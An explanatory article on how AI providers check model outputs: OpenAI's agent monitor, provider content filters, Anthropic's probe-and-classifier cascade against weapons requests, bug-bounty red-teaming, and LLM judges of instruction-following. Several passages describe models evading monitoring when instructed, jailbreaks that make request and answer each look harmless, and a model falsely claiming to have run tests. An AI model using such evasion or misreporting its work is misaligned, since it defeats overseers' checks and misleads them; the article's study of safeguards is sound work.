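OpenAI's monitor automatically pauses or ends a conversation only for potentially serious problems. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of photographs and describe the result in three bullet points. If the agent starts deleting other folders, the monitor may detect this and pause the conversation. But nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the monitor would react if the agent tidied the right folder and wrote five bullet points instead of three.

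The monitor also runs alongside the agent's work instead of approving each action first. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, and that it may miss some misbehaviour. What it can do depends on the product. In some products, it can pause the agent, and the user can read an explanation and decide whether the agent should resume. In one kind of API request, which keeps no record linking successive steps, it can alert the developer but cannot pause the conversation.

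OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, meaning how well the model itself behaves as intended, as "the primary lever" and monitoring its agents as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. A check that relies on private reasoning could therefore become less useful as models improve, though OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

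### Google, Microsoft and the overall picture

Google's Gemini API lets developers adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, they choose how likely a violation must be before the filter blocks the answer, or turn the filter off. Protections against the most serious material, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. When a filter blocks an answer, the API withholds the text and returns a code giving safety as the reason. Other codes cover problems such as reciting copyrighted text too closely, but none covers a missed word limit.

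Microsoft's standard filters for OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud platform, cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, they block content rated medium severity or higher. Developers can add detectors for protected text and code. Microsoft also offers tools that check for problems other than harm. One tests whether an answer is supported by documents the developer supplied, and another checks whether an agent's tool use matches the user's request. Developers have to opt in to both, and neither is a general check on format or length.

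| Provider | What the main documented checks look for | What can follow | Nearest thing to a check on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity, biology, building competing models, extracting reasoning, other policy violations | A refusal, or an answer from another Claude model | None described |
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse, self-harm, agents acting outside instructions | A paused stream, a blocked answer, or a paused or ended conversation | A monitor for serious overreach by agents |
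| Google, Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content | Withheld text with a reason code | None described |
| Microsoft, Azure | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material | A blocked or shortened answer with a reason code | Optional tools for unsupported claims and mismatched agent actions |

The developer documents describe what the APIs do, and a company's consumer app may have further checks. The API and the app can differ even for the same model, as in the Fable 5 case.

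### What the developer can see

Every successful response from Claude's API includes a stop reason, a short code for why the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven: a natural finish, the developer's token limit, a stop phrase set by the developer, a tool call, a pause during a long series of tool calls, a refusal, and a lack of room for more conversation.

None of the seven codes means "broke the user's instruction". If a user asks for 100 words and Claude writes 130, the code is "end_turn", which marks a natural finish, and an answer of exactly 100 words gets the same code. The code alone can't rule out a hidden checker that makes the model rewrite bad answers before the user sees them, but Claude's low scores on IFBench are evidence against one.

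Refusals are easier to recognise, but Claude's API delivers them as successful responses, so software that only watches for errors will miss them. Each refusal includes a category for the kind of rule involved and an explanation in ordinary English, though the wording of the explanation varies. Anthropic's guide gives the example "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." AWS, which also sells access to Claude, shows a different sentence for a cybersecurity refusal, which mentions restrictions and Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic warns developers not to build software that depends on the exact words.

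It is harder to tell whether a classifier or the model itself refused. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier produces the "refusal" code, while the model declines in ordinary text. But Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes both as producing the "refusal" code, with the category identifying the classifier. The two pages can't both be right about every case, unless they describe different versions of the service. A named category is good evidence that a classifier fired, but a refusal code without one leaves some doubt.

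### What the user can see

An ordinary user sees none of these codes. Anthropic's apps show a notice when a question is passed from Fable 5 to another model, so the changed model name is a reliable sign there. But many people use Claude through an operator's service, such as an airline's help page. The API reports a fallback to the operator, who decides whether to tell the customer. Anthropic also encourages developers to write their own refusal messages. An apology on the airline's page could therefore result from a classifier's refusal, a server fault or a rule in the airline's software.

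A fixed message is another clue, because a separate filter often produces the same sentence each time, while a model that refuses usually refers to the request and varies its wording. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin to answer, stop at the name, and show an error saying that it was unable to produce a response. Rewording the request rarely helped. Many people guessed that a powerful person with that name had arranged to be hidden.

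OpenAI told the Guardian in early December that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name "David Mayer" and prevented it from appearing in answers. This shows that a tool separate from the model's ordinary writing blocked the name. The statement didn't explain why the tool had flagged it. OpenAI soon fixed the problem for this name, but a few others continued to cause the error for a time, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false claims by ChatGPT, and the law professor Jonathan Turley.

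In this case, the user only asked the model to write a specific name, and the model was apparently about to do so when the tool stopped it. A user who sees a fixed error message can therefore tell that some check exists, but not that it tests whether the answer followed the request.

Text that disappears is even stronger evidence of a check, because a model can't remove tokens that have already reached the screen. In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek found that it started to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, sometimes at length. The app then replaced the text with a short message saying that the subject was beyond its scope and suggesting a different one.

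DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so outsiders could run the model without the company's app. Reporters at Wired compared the official app with the same model on another company's servers and on their own computer. Only the app withdrew answers, so the check was part of DeepSeek's service and not of the model itself. The other copies could discuss more but still gave slanted or evasive answers on some Chinese political topics, which the reporters attributed to training.

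Most signs are more ambiguous than this. When one of Astra's classifiers pauses the stream, the user may notice only a short delay, which could equally come from a busy server. OpenAI also applies stricter limits on cybersecurity help to accounts it considers risky. It trained the model to refuse more under these limits, so a refusal would presumably read like any other. Two people could therefore get different answers to the same question without knowing why.

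An answer that arrives normally is the hardest to interpret. It may have passed several checks for dangerous content, or none may have applied. Either way, its arrival doesn't show that a program compared it with the user's instructions.

### Asking the model

A chatbot usually has no information about whether its last answer was checked, though it may sound confident when a user asks. The model works from the text it is given and from what it learned in training. A classifier runs as a separate program, and its result reaches the model only if the provider's software adds it to that text.

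For example, if a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, Anthropic falls back to a second model and gives it the text written so far, but not the first model's other output. If a user later asks the second model whether it wrote the whole answer, it might well answer yes, although the API's record would show that the first model wrote part of it.

The silent safeguard would have been even harder for a model to report. A model can at least read text added to its prompt, but a steering vector or a few altered weights add no text for it to read. A weakened Fable 5 could therefore have told users that it was working normally without intending to deceive them.

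Research on introspection, the ability of models to report on their own internal processes, gives little reason for more confidence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its activations showed two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1 instead of these processes.

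Later that year, Anthropic researchers inserted the pattern for a particular concept, such as loud text, into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the experiment, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. In some of those cases, it identified the concept before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. But even perfect reports on a model's own activations would contain no information about a program that reads the finished answer on another server.

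Models also falsely claim to have run checks. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't, and another in which it reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. In interviews, the model repeatedly asked Anthropic to compare what it said about itself with evidence of its internal states. That request is sensible, but it doesn't make the model's other statements more accurate.

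There is an exception when the provider has told the model something true. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a notice that the model may receive reminders when a person's message triggers a classifier. If Claude tells a user about these reminders, it is repeating information from Anthropic, so the statement has some value. It still doesn't show whether a classifier read a particular answer, and the information may be out of date or missing in an operator's service built on the same model.

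If a chatbot says, "I checked my answer and it is exactly 100 words", that statement doesn't show that it ran a check or that the count is right. Counting the words is a quicker and far more reliable way to find out.

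## How does a classifier that watches a model's answers work?

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a classifier system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A very small program scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score is high enough, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, a larger model also examines the exchange. The system stops about one query in 2,000.

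### Turning written rules into training examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but a provider probably has few real conversations about making chemical weapons to use as examples. Anthropic therefore has language models write most of the examples. It starts from a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution (a separate document from *Claude's Constitution*). In the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

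Anthropic uses a model that it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes requests in each category, along with both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would make the training data worse. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and changing the system prompt. A third model writes examples that imitate known ways around safeguards. Anthropic adds harmless text from outside contractors and fine-tunes a language model on the whole collection to predict whether an exchange is harmful.

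The permitted list is a large part of how the classifier avoids false positives. It covers baking, fireworks and making a sandwich, and some of its entries reuse words from the restricted list. For example, "scaling up production" is restricted for certain chemicals, but scaling up agricultural production is explicitly permitted. This presumably stops the classifier from reacting to the phrase alone.

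To cover a new danger, Anthropic can rewrite the categories and generate new examples, without waiting for people to collect and label real ones.

### Why the classifier reads the request too

The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The answer classifier had no access to the request, and some answers make sense only alongside it. For example, "Heat it gently for an hour, then strain it" could be a step in making jam or something dangerous.

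In later tests, people got past this system by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Such methods also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. The loss varied enough between methods that the researchers expected attackers to find ones that weakened the model less.

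Anthropic used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. It scores the request first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The software stores its computations for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reread the whole exchange for each new batch. Anthropic ran its existing request classifier on whole exchanges, without any special training for this task.

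The drawback was that a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now had to read the answers instead of a small internal model, which raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running the best available classifier on everything wastes most of the computing. Anthropic's later versions use a cascade, a two-stage check like OpenAI's, in which the first classifier needs little computing and the second, which needs much more, reads only what the first flags. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so Anthropic can make that classifier very sensitive.

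In Anthropic's first cascade, both classifiers were language models. The smaller one was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If checking all traffic with the larger model would take 1 unit of compute, the smaller model used about 0.33 units and the larger one 0.10. The smaller model accounted for roughly 77% of the total because it checked all traffic.

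The next version replaced the lightweight first-stage model with a linear probe. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sends about 5,500 to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system stops about 50 of these, so more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalates continue as normal. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the Haiku classifier never examines it, which is the weak point of any cascade.

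### The probe's formula

As Claude processes each token, it computes activations at every layer, the successive stages of calculation inside the model. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t from all the layers, W is the list of weights that the probe learned in training, and b is the constant. The result, zₜ, is called a logit. A second formula turns it into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

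pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95% and −3 means about 5%. The probe uses the activations from one token at a time, but these depend on everything before that token, including the request, so the probe scores the exchange as a whole.

The probe adds little computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. The paper estimates that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token, or some 21,000 times as many.

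In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the best probe used every layer and missed about 1.4% of attacks. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The best probe outperformed the small language model from the first cascade and nearly matched the Haiku classifier. But it also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is one reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

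### Averaging over 16 tokens

The probe produces a new logit for every token, and a single odd word can push one of them very high. In training, the software therefore averages the latest 16:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average logit is −3.375, which gives about 3%. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 3, the average is 3, so sustained evidence still gives a high probability of about 95%.

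A longer average suppresses more noise but reacts more slowly. If the logits suddenly change from −4 to 4, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. Anthropic tried several lengths and got the best results at around 16.

The deployed version uses a slightly different calculation, an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more influence. The software updates one running score with each new token, so it doesn't have to store the last 16 values for every conversation.

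### Training on a label for the whole exchange

Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous, an ordinary training method would push the probe towards "harmful" on that paragraph in one example and towards "harmless" in the other. The probe would end up giving the paragraph about a 50% chance of being harmful.

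Anthropic avoids this by giving the tokens unequal weight. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the probe's predictions are wrong. At each token the ordinary loss, Lₜ, is −ln(p) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probability from the averaged logit. The total is a weighted sum:

loss = Σ wₜ · Lₜ, with wₜ = e^(sₜ/τ) / Σ e^(sᵤ/τ)

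The second sum runs over all scored positions u in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Anthropic set it to 1.

In an exchange with four scored positions and averaged logits of −3, −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets about 99.3% of the weight.

| Correct label for the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
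|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores were appropriate, since they stayed low during the innocent opening and rose when the danger appeared. Equal weights would penalise the low opening scores heavily, while softmax weights barely penalise them. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score is a serious mistake, because in use it could help stop the rest of the answer. Softmax weights penalise that mistake almost four times as heavily as equal weights would.

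Averaging and softmax weighting each improved the probe in Anthropic's tests, and using both worked best. They also outperformed the 2025 training method, which tracked the highest score so far in each exchange.

### Combining the two scores

Once the probe has escalated an exchange, the system combines its logit with the one from the Haiku classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

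Suppose a chemistry student asks about a reaction, and the probe gives a logit of 2 while the Haiku classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. If the classifier had given 1.5 instead, the score would be 1.10 + 0.675 = 1.775, or about 86%. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the answer would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On exchanges from the attack tests, the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less closely than those of two separate language models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the work, adds that an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes more easily than its internal activations. The measured benefit of combining classifiers may be slightly too high, because in these comparisons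 the researchers chose the best mix of scores using the same exchanges on which they measured success. However, an equal mix did almost as well, so the exact weights don't seem to matter much.

### Four versions compared

The paper compares four systems, the first of which is Anthropic's own rebuild of the 2025 design. A compute figure of 3.5 means 3.5% of the compute used by that rebuild's classifiers, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

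| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Failures and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 |

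The clearest result is that the final system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third systems, and updating the main classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself.

The failure rates are much less certain because there were very few failures. If the final system were no better than the rebuilt 2025 design, testers would have found about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries on average, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The combined results for the three systems that read whole exchanges are better evidence that reading the request helps than any single row. Together, those systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system that didn't read whole exchanges.

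The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. All the refusal rates include correct detections as well as false positives. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. In the paper's main text, the figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system typically scores real traffic without acting on it, but in an appendix caption it comes from the first week after deployment.

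### Why 0.073% and not 0.38%?

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The rebuilt version refused 0.073% of traffic, a much lower figure. The designs are similar, but the two measurements differ in almost every other way.

The 2025 figure amounts to about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that the increase wasn't statistically significant. Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The rebuilt ones also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which one might expect to cause more refusals.

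The threshold probably explains much of the gap. Both teams tuned their classifiers partly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In 2025, Anthropic accepted a false positive rate of up to 5% on WildChat conversations with a single user message. For the rebuild, it set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. An early version from 2025, tuned for maximum protection, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

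Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% compared with the rebuilt system, whose refusals Anthropic measured in a more similar way.

### How Anthropic looked for failures

Anthropic paid outsiders to try to defeat each system, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

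Language models graded the answers against a list of key points they had drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of the unguarded model's answer. A method counted as a serious failure of the system if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. Anthropic then divided the number of such methods by the number of test queries. It left out participants whose queries the classifiers rarely refused, because those participants might have been using the free access for something else.

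Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, after about 30 hours of work. They found no method that succeeded on all eight questions, whereas four methods had done so against the rebuilt 2025 design.

The test conditions differed across systems. Anthropic replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants better guidance before testing the two cascades. The classifiers also guarded different Claude models. A bounty programme may also miss attacks that a determined expert would find. Specialists outside the programme found methods that worked broadly against the cascade of two language models, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

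Detection also helps only if the rest of the software acts on it in time. During the 2025 tests, a fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Even without a fault, a streaming check can stop an answer too late. In a separate analysis of about 10,000 attacks in 2025, Anthropic cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, and a language model judged what was left. In 1.17% of the attacks, the user would already have received harmful information.

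### Other ways to build the check

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise between streaming an answer and holding all of it back. The model writes into a small buffer, a classifier checks each completed sentence, and the software releases only the sentences that pass. At 25 words a second, waiting for a 20-word sentence adds under a second of delay, plus the time the check takes. The paper argues that judging every token separately leads to unstable decisions and frequent false positives. Anthropic's 16-token average addresses much the same problem.

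A classifier that checks sentence by sentence is still judging an unfinished answer. *FreoStream* (2026) emphasises that all streaming checks have this limit. Kavumba and Wataoka's forecasting method is meant to ease the problem, and it performed strongly when they trained it on models from two families, Gemma and Qwen.

Developers who don't want to train a classifier can download an open guard model such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. These models sort text into categories such as violence and sexual content, and they work with any chat model because they need only its text. A probe reads the chat model's activations, so an operator that uses a closed model through an API generally can't build one.

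Google has reached a design similar to Anthropic's, at least for requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination used Flash on about 8% of requests and made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

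Their results also show how much the averaging method matters. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole text missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of those in very long texts, where a few dangerous lines barely changed the average. A more elaborate probe that took the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens missed 3.0% of the long ones. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of legitimate questions about cybersecurity, which more closely resembled attacks.

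These checks all stop or withhold text, but *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes one that makes the model rewrite it. The software divides the answer into claims, short stretches that each make a complete statement. It treats a claim as finished when the claim has reached a minimum length and the model gives a high probability to a full stop or a new line. A guard model then scores the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the software deletes the latest claim and has the model try again from the end of the previous one. If the model keeps failing, the software slightly alters the model's stored computations so that it produces something different.

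Rewriting one claim is faster than rewriting a whole answer. In tests on small Llama models, generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds per request. The claim-by-claim method took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the software reused computations for claims that had already passed. The guard model also rated its answers as safer.

Kang and colleagues also use a sample of the system's answers to calculate an upper limit on the remaining risk. The true risk is below that limit with high probability. But they define risk as 1 minus the guard model's own probability that the answer is safe, so a dangerous answer counts as low risk if the guard assigns it a high probability of being safe. The guarantee limits how often the system will produce answers the guard rates as unsafe, and its practical value depends on how good the guard is.

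### What this kind of classifier can't detect

An exchange classifier receives the user's instructions along with the model's answer, so its input for the 130-word answer about the water cycle would include the 100-word limit. The classifier would still let the answer through, because harmless answers are labeled "harmless" in its training examples whatever their length.

Such a classifier detects only the categories its developers chose, even when an exchange is harmful in some other way. In Anthropic's 2025 constitution for chemical weapons, the content to treat as harmless includes making a fake ID, creating ransomware and running a Ponzi scheme. These fall outside the category this classifier was meant to detect, so other safeguards have to handle them.

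To check whether answers follow instructions, the classifier would need training examples that teach it to compare each answer with the request it responds to, across every kind of request people make. Adding "answers over 100 words" to the restricted list wouldn't help, because one user may want at most 100 words and another may want 500.

Heo and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model complies with its instructions, using the model's activations, which reflect the request as well as the answer. Checking answers this way might take little compute, but their probes didn't generalize to kinds of instruction missing from the training data.

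## Can a checker verify ordinary instructions such as length, format or scope?

A checker can verify many ordinary instructions if someone sets it up to do so. A short program can count words or confirm that an answer is valid JSON. A second language model can judge whether an answer is friendly enough or strays into legal advice, but it makes mistakes. Some requests are so vague that two careful people would disagree about whether an answer follows them.

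A few operators already run checks like these, using rules they wrote in advance. The best-documented example is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, where a second model checks each answer before the user sees it.

### Code, a judge or neither

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, uses code to check rules about format, vocabulary and sentence structure. It uses an LLM judge for rules about meaning and for business and legal requirements. Other tests divide the work similarly. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), researchers use programs to check explicit rules because the results take few resources to produce and are easy to reproduce.

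| Instruction | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Count the words | Deciding whether "well-known" is one word or two |
| JSON with three named fields | Parse the answer and look for the fields | The values can still be wrong |
| No bullet points | Search for lines that start with a bullet | A numbered list may slip through |
| Friendly tone | LLM judge | People differ on what sounds friendly |
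| No legal advice | LLM judge | Information and advice overlap |
| "Make it better" | Almost none | The request has no agreed meaning |

Code gives the same result every time, but a programmer first has to specify every detail of the check. An answer can have 100 words by one counting rule and 102 by another.

A developer can write the requirement for an LLM judge in plain English. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* tested its judge against two experts' assessments of 250 answers. The agreement score between the judge and the experts was about 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the two experts.

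An LLM judge and human raters can also disagree because a request is vague. In one example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the answer to the prompt "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief". The judge accepted this as following the instruction, but the raters considered it a poor response, presumably because they expected an explanation of a particular belief. The researchers found 176 cases in which the raters saw a weak connection between prompt and answer but the judge saw a strong one, and most of them followed this pattern. Neither reading is plainly wrong, so a more accurate judge wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

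Extracting the requirements from a message is hard to automate too. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests LLM judges, turned each instruction into a checklist that people then revised. People also removed ambiguous comparisons, such as two answers that both broke a rule, one less badly than the other. A live service would have nobody to do this between the user's message and the reply. If the user asked for "every detail, in 20 words", the checker would have to reject every answer or choose which requirement to ignore.

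### Guaranteeing a format as the model writes

Constrained decoding can guarantee some formats without a later check. Suppose a benefits service needs an answer in the form {"eligible": true} or {"eligible": false}. The model has just written the colon, and its probabilities for the next token are 60% for "Yes", 30% for "true" and 10% for "false". The required format doesn't allow "Yes" there, so the software sets that probability to zero and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. It then picks a token as usual. Because the software does this at every step, a completed answer has to fit the format.

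Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output as it is generated, can make the model follow a format more reliably than training alone. OpenAI's Structured Outputs, launched in August 2024, let developers supply a schema, a description of the fields and types of value they wanted, and constrained the model's output to match it. OpenAI reported that, on its own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. Training brought a new version of GPT-4o to 93%, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. These figures are two years old, but the technique doesn't depend on a particular model.

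The guarantee covers only the form of the answer. {"eligible": true} is valid JSON even if the applicant isn't eligible. A schema can require a text field called "summary", but it can't ensure that the summary is accurate, polite or free of legal advice. An answer can also end early, for example when it reaches the token limit, and leave the JSON incomplete. In OpenAI's version the model can refuse, and the API then returns a refusal instead of the requested fields.

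Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026) report in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* that production systems commonly combine constrained formats with a program that checks the result and triggers a new draft if the result fails.

### Generate, check, regenerate

A regeneration loop works like this:

1. The model writes a complete draft, which the software holds back.
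2. The checker tests the draft against one or more rules.
3. If the draft passes, the software sends it to the user.
4. If it fails, the software asks for another draft, perhaps adding a note such as "130 words; the limit is 100".
5. After a set number of failures, the software gives up and shows a standard message, sends the best draft so far, or passes the case to a person.

Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a design document for a software extension that connects websites to language models, describes a check that can allow an answer, redact part of it, deny it, request a new draft or require a person's approval.

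Three numbers determine how much the loop helps: p, the chance that a draft complies; s, the chance that the checker passes a good draft; and f, the chance that it passes a bad one. The share of all drafts that are good and pass is ps, and the share that are bad and pass is (1 − p)f. Among the answers that reach users, the share that comply is therefore:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 80% of drafts comply (p = 0.8), and the checker passes 95% of those (s = 0.95) and 10% of the rest (f = 0.1). Out of 100 drafts, it releases 76 that comply and 2 that don't, so about 97% of released answers comply. If it passes half of the bad drafts (f = 0.5), it releases 10 of them, and compliance falls to about 88%.

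With f = 0.1, the checker rejects 22% of drafts. If drafts are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.22³, or about 1%. The model writes only 1.27 drafts per request on average, but some users wait for three drafts and three checks.

Drafts often aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a request may misunderstand it the same way every time. As an extreme case, suppose the model always complies with four-fifths of requests and never complies with the rest. A single draft still has an 80% chance of complying, but writing new drafts doesn't help. On the requests the model never complies with, each new draft only gives the checker another chance to approve a bad answer by mistake.

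| Up to three drafts, p = 0.8, s = 0.95 | User gets a compliant answer | User gets a non-compliant answer | User gets no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker, one draft | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| f = 0.1, independent drafts | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| f = 0.5, independent drafts | 88.1% | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| f = 0.1, same mistake every time | 80.0% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

In the last row, the loop still keeps most bad answers from users, but those users get no answer instead. The row assumes that the checker judges each draft independently. If the checker also repeats its mistakes, the extra drafts make no difference. A note explaining what went wrong might help the model stop repeating a mistake, but the process then becomes partly the model revising its own work.

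For a word limit, the checker can be a program that makes no errors (s = 1 and f = 0). The model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained followed 89.3% of length instructions. If its failures were independent from draft to draft, and a word counter checked three drafts per request, about one request in 800 would have no compliant draft. Real failures probably cluster on difficult requests, so the true proportion would be higher.

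### How often LLM judges are wrong

Both values of f in the example are realistic. In the test by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 81.5% of answers, but only 57.4% were good. It must therefore have passed at least 24.1 of the 42.6 bad answers in every 100, which makes f at least 0.57.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives a more complete measurement for a newer model. The researchers asked GPT-5.3-Codex to translate programming problems from ordinary English into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. They then asked it to judge its own specifications. A separate evaluator tested the specifications on concrete cases, accepting 336 and rejecting 191.

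| Evaluator's verdict | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| 336 accepted | 310 | 26 |
| 191 rejected | 49 | 142 |

Here p is 0.64, s is 0.92 and f is 0.26. If a service had released only the specifications that the judge passed, 310 of 359 (86%) would have been right, which is much better than 64%. About one in seven would still have been wrong, and for each of these the evaluator had found a concrete case that exposed the error.

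Other judges are too strict. For *D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of data-analysis tasks, one researcher checked 52 outputs that GPT-5.2 had also judged. The two agreed on 48, and GPT-5.2 rejected the other four, which the researcher accepted. This gives an s of 0.87 and an f of zero, but only about 21 of the outputs were bad, so the true f could still be above 0.1. The developers preferred this kind of error because they could discard a few good tasks without much harm. It might matter more in a chat service, where it would mean rejecting 13% of good answers.

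The prompt given to the judge can change whether it errs toward accepting or rejecting work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models as judges of whether computer programs met their written requirements. The judges often rejected correct programs, and this became severe when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. In several tests, one model accepted almost no faulty programs when it also had to explain its verdict, but it rejected more correct ones. Asking a judge to think harder about possible faults may lead it to report more of them, including some that don't exist.

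Judges also have more trouble with long material. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority verdict of three people on each of 200 samples of work by coding agents. The models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read certain files. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant following every action through a long log and working out the combined result.

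In *ANCHOR* (2026), another test of coding agents, the judge agreed with people on 89.4% of 480 checklist items. Agreement was lower where instructions had to be followed in a particular order. The judge was also more lenient than people when an agent mentioned a rule in its final report but hadn't obeyed it. A judge might be similarly lenient with a chat answer that claims to have kept a friendly tone but hasn't.

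To validate its judges, *SEQUOR* randomly paired 500 tasks with 500 rules and had models write one answer that followed the rule and one that deliberately broke it. All four judges tested were better at spotting violations than at confirming compliance. Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental near misses, so the test may overstate how well the judges detect bad answers.

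### Training a checker for one rule

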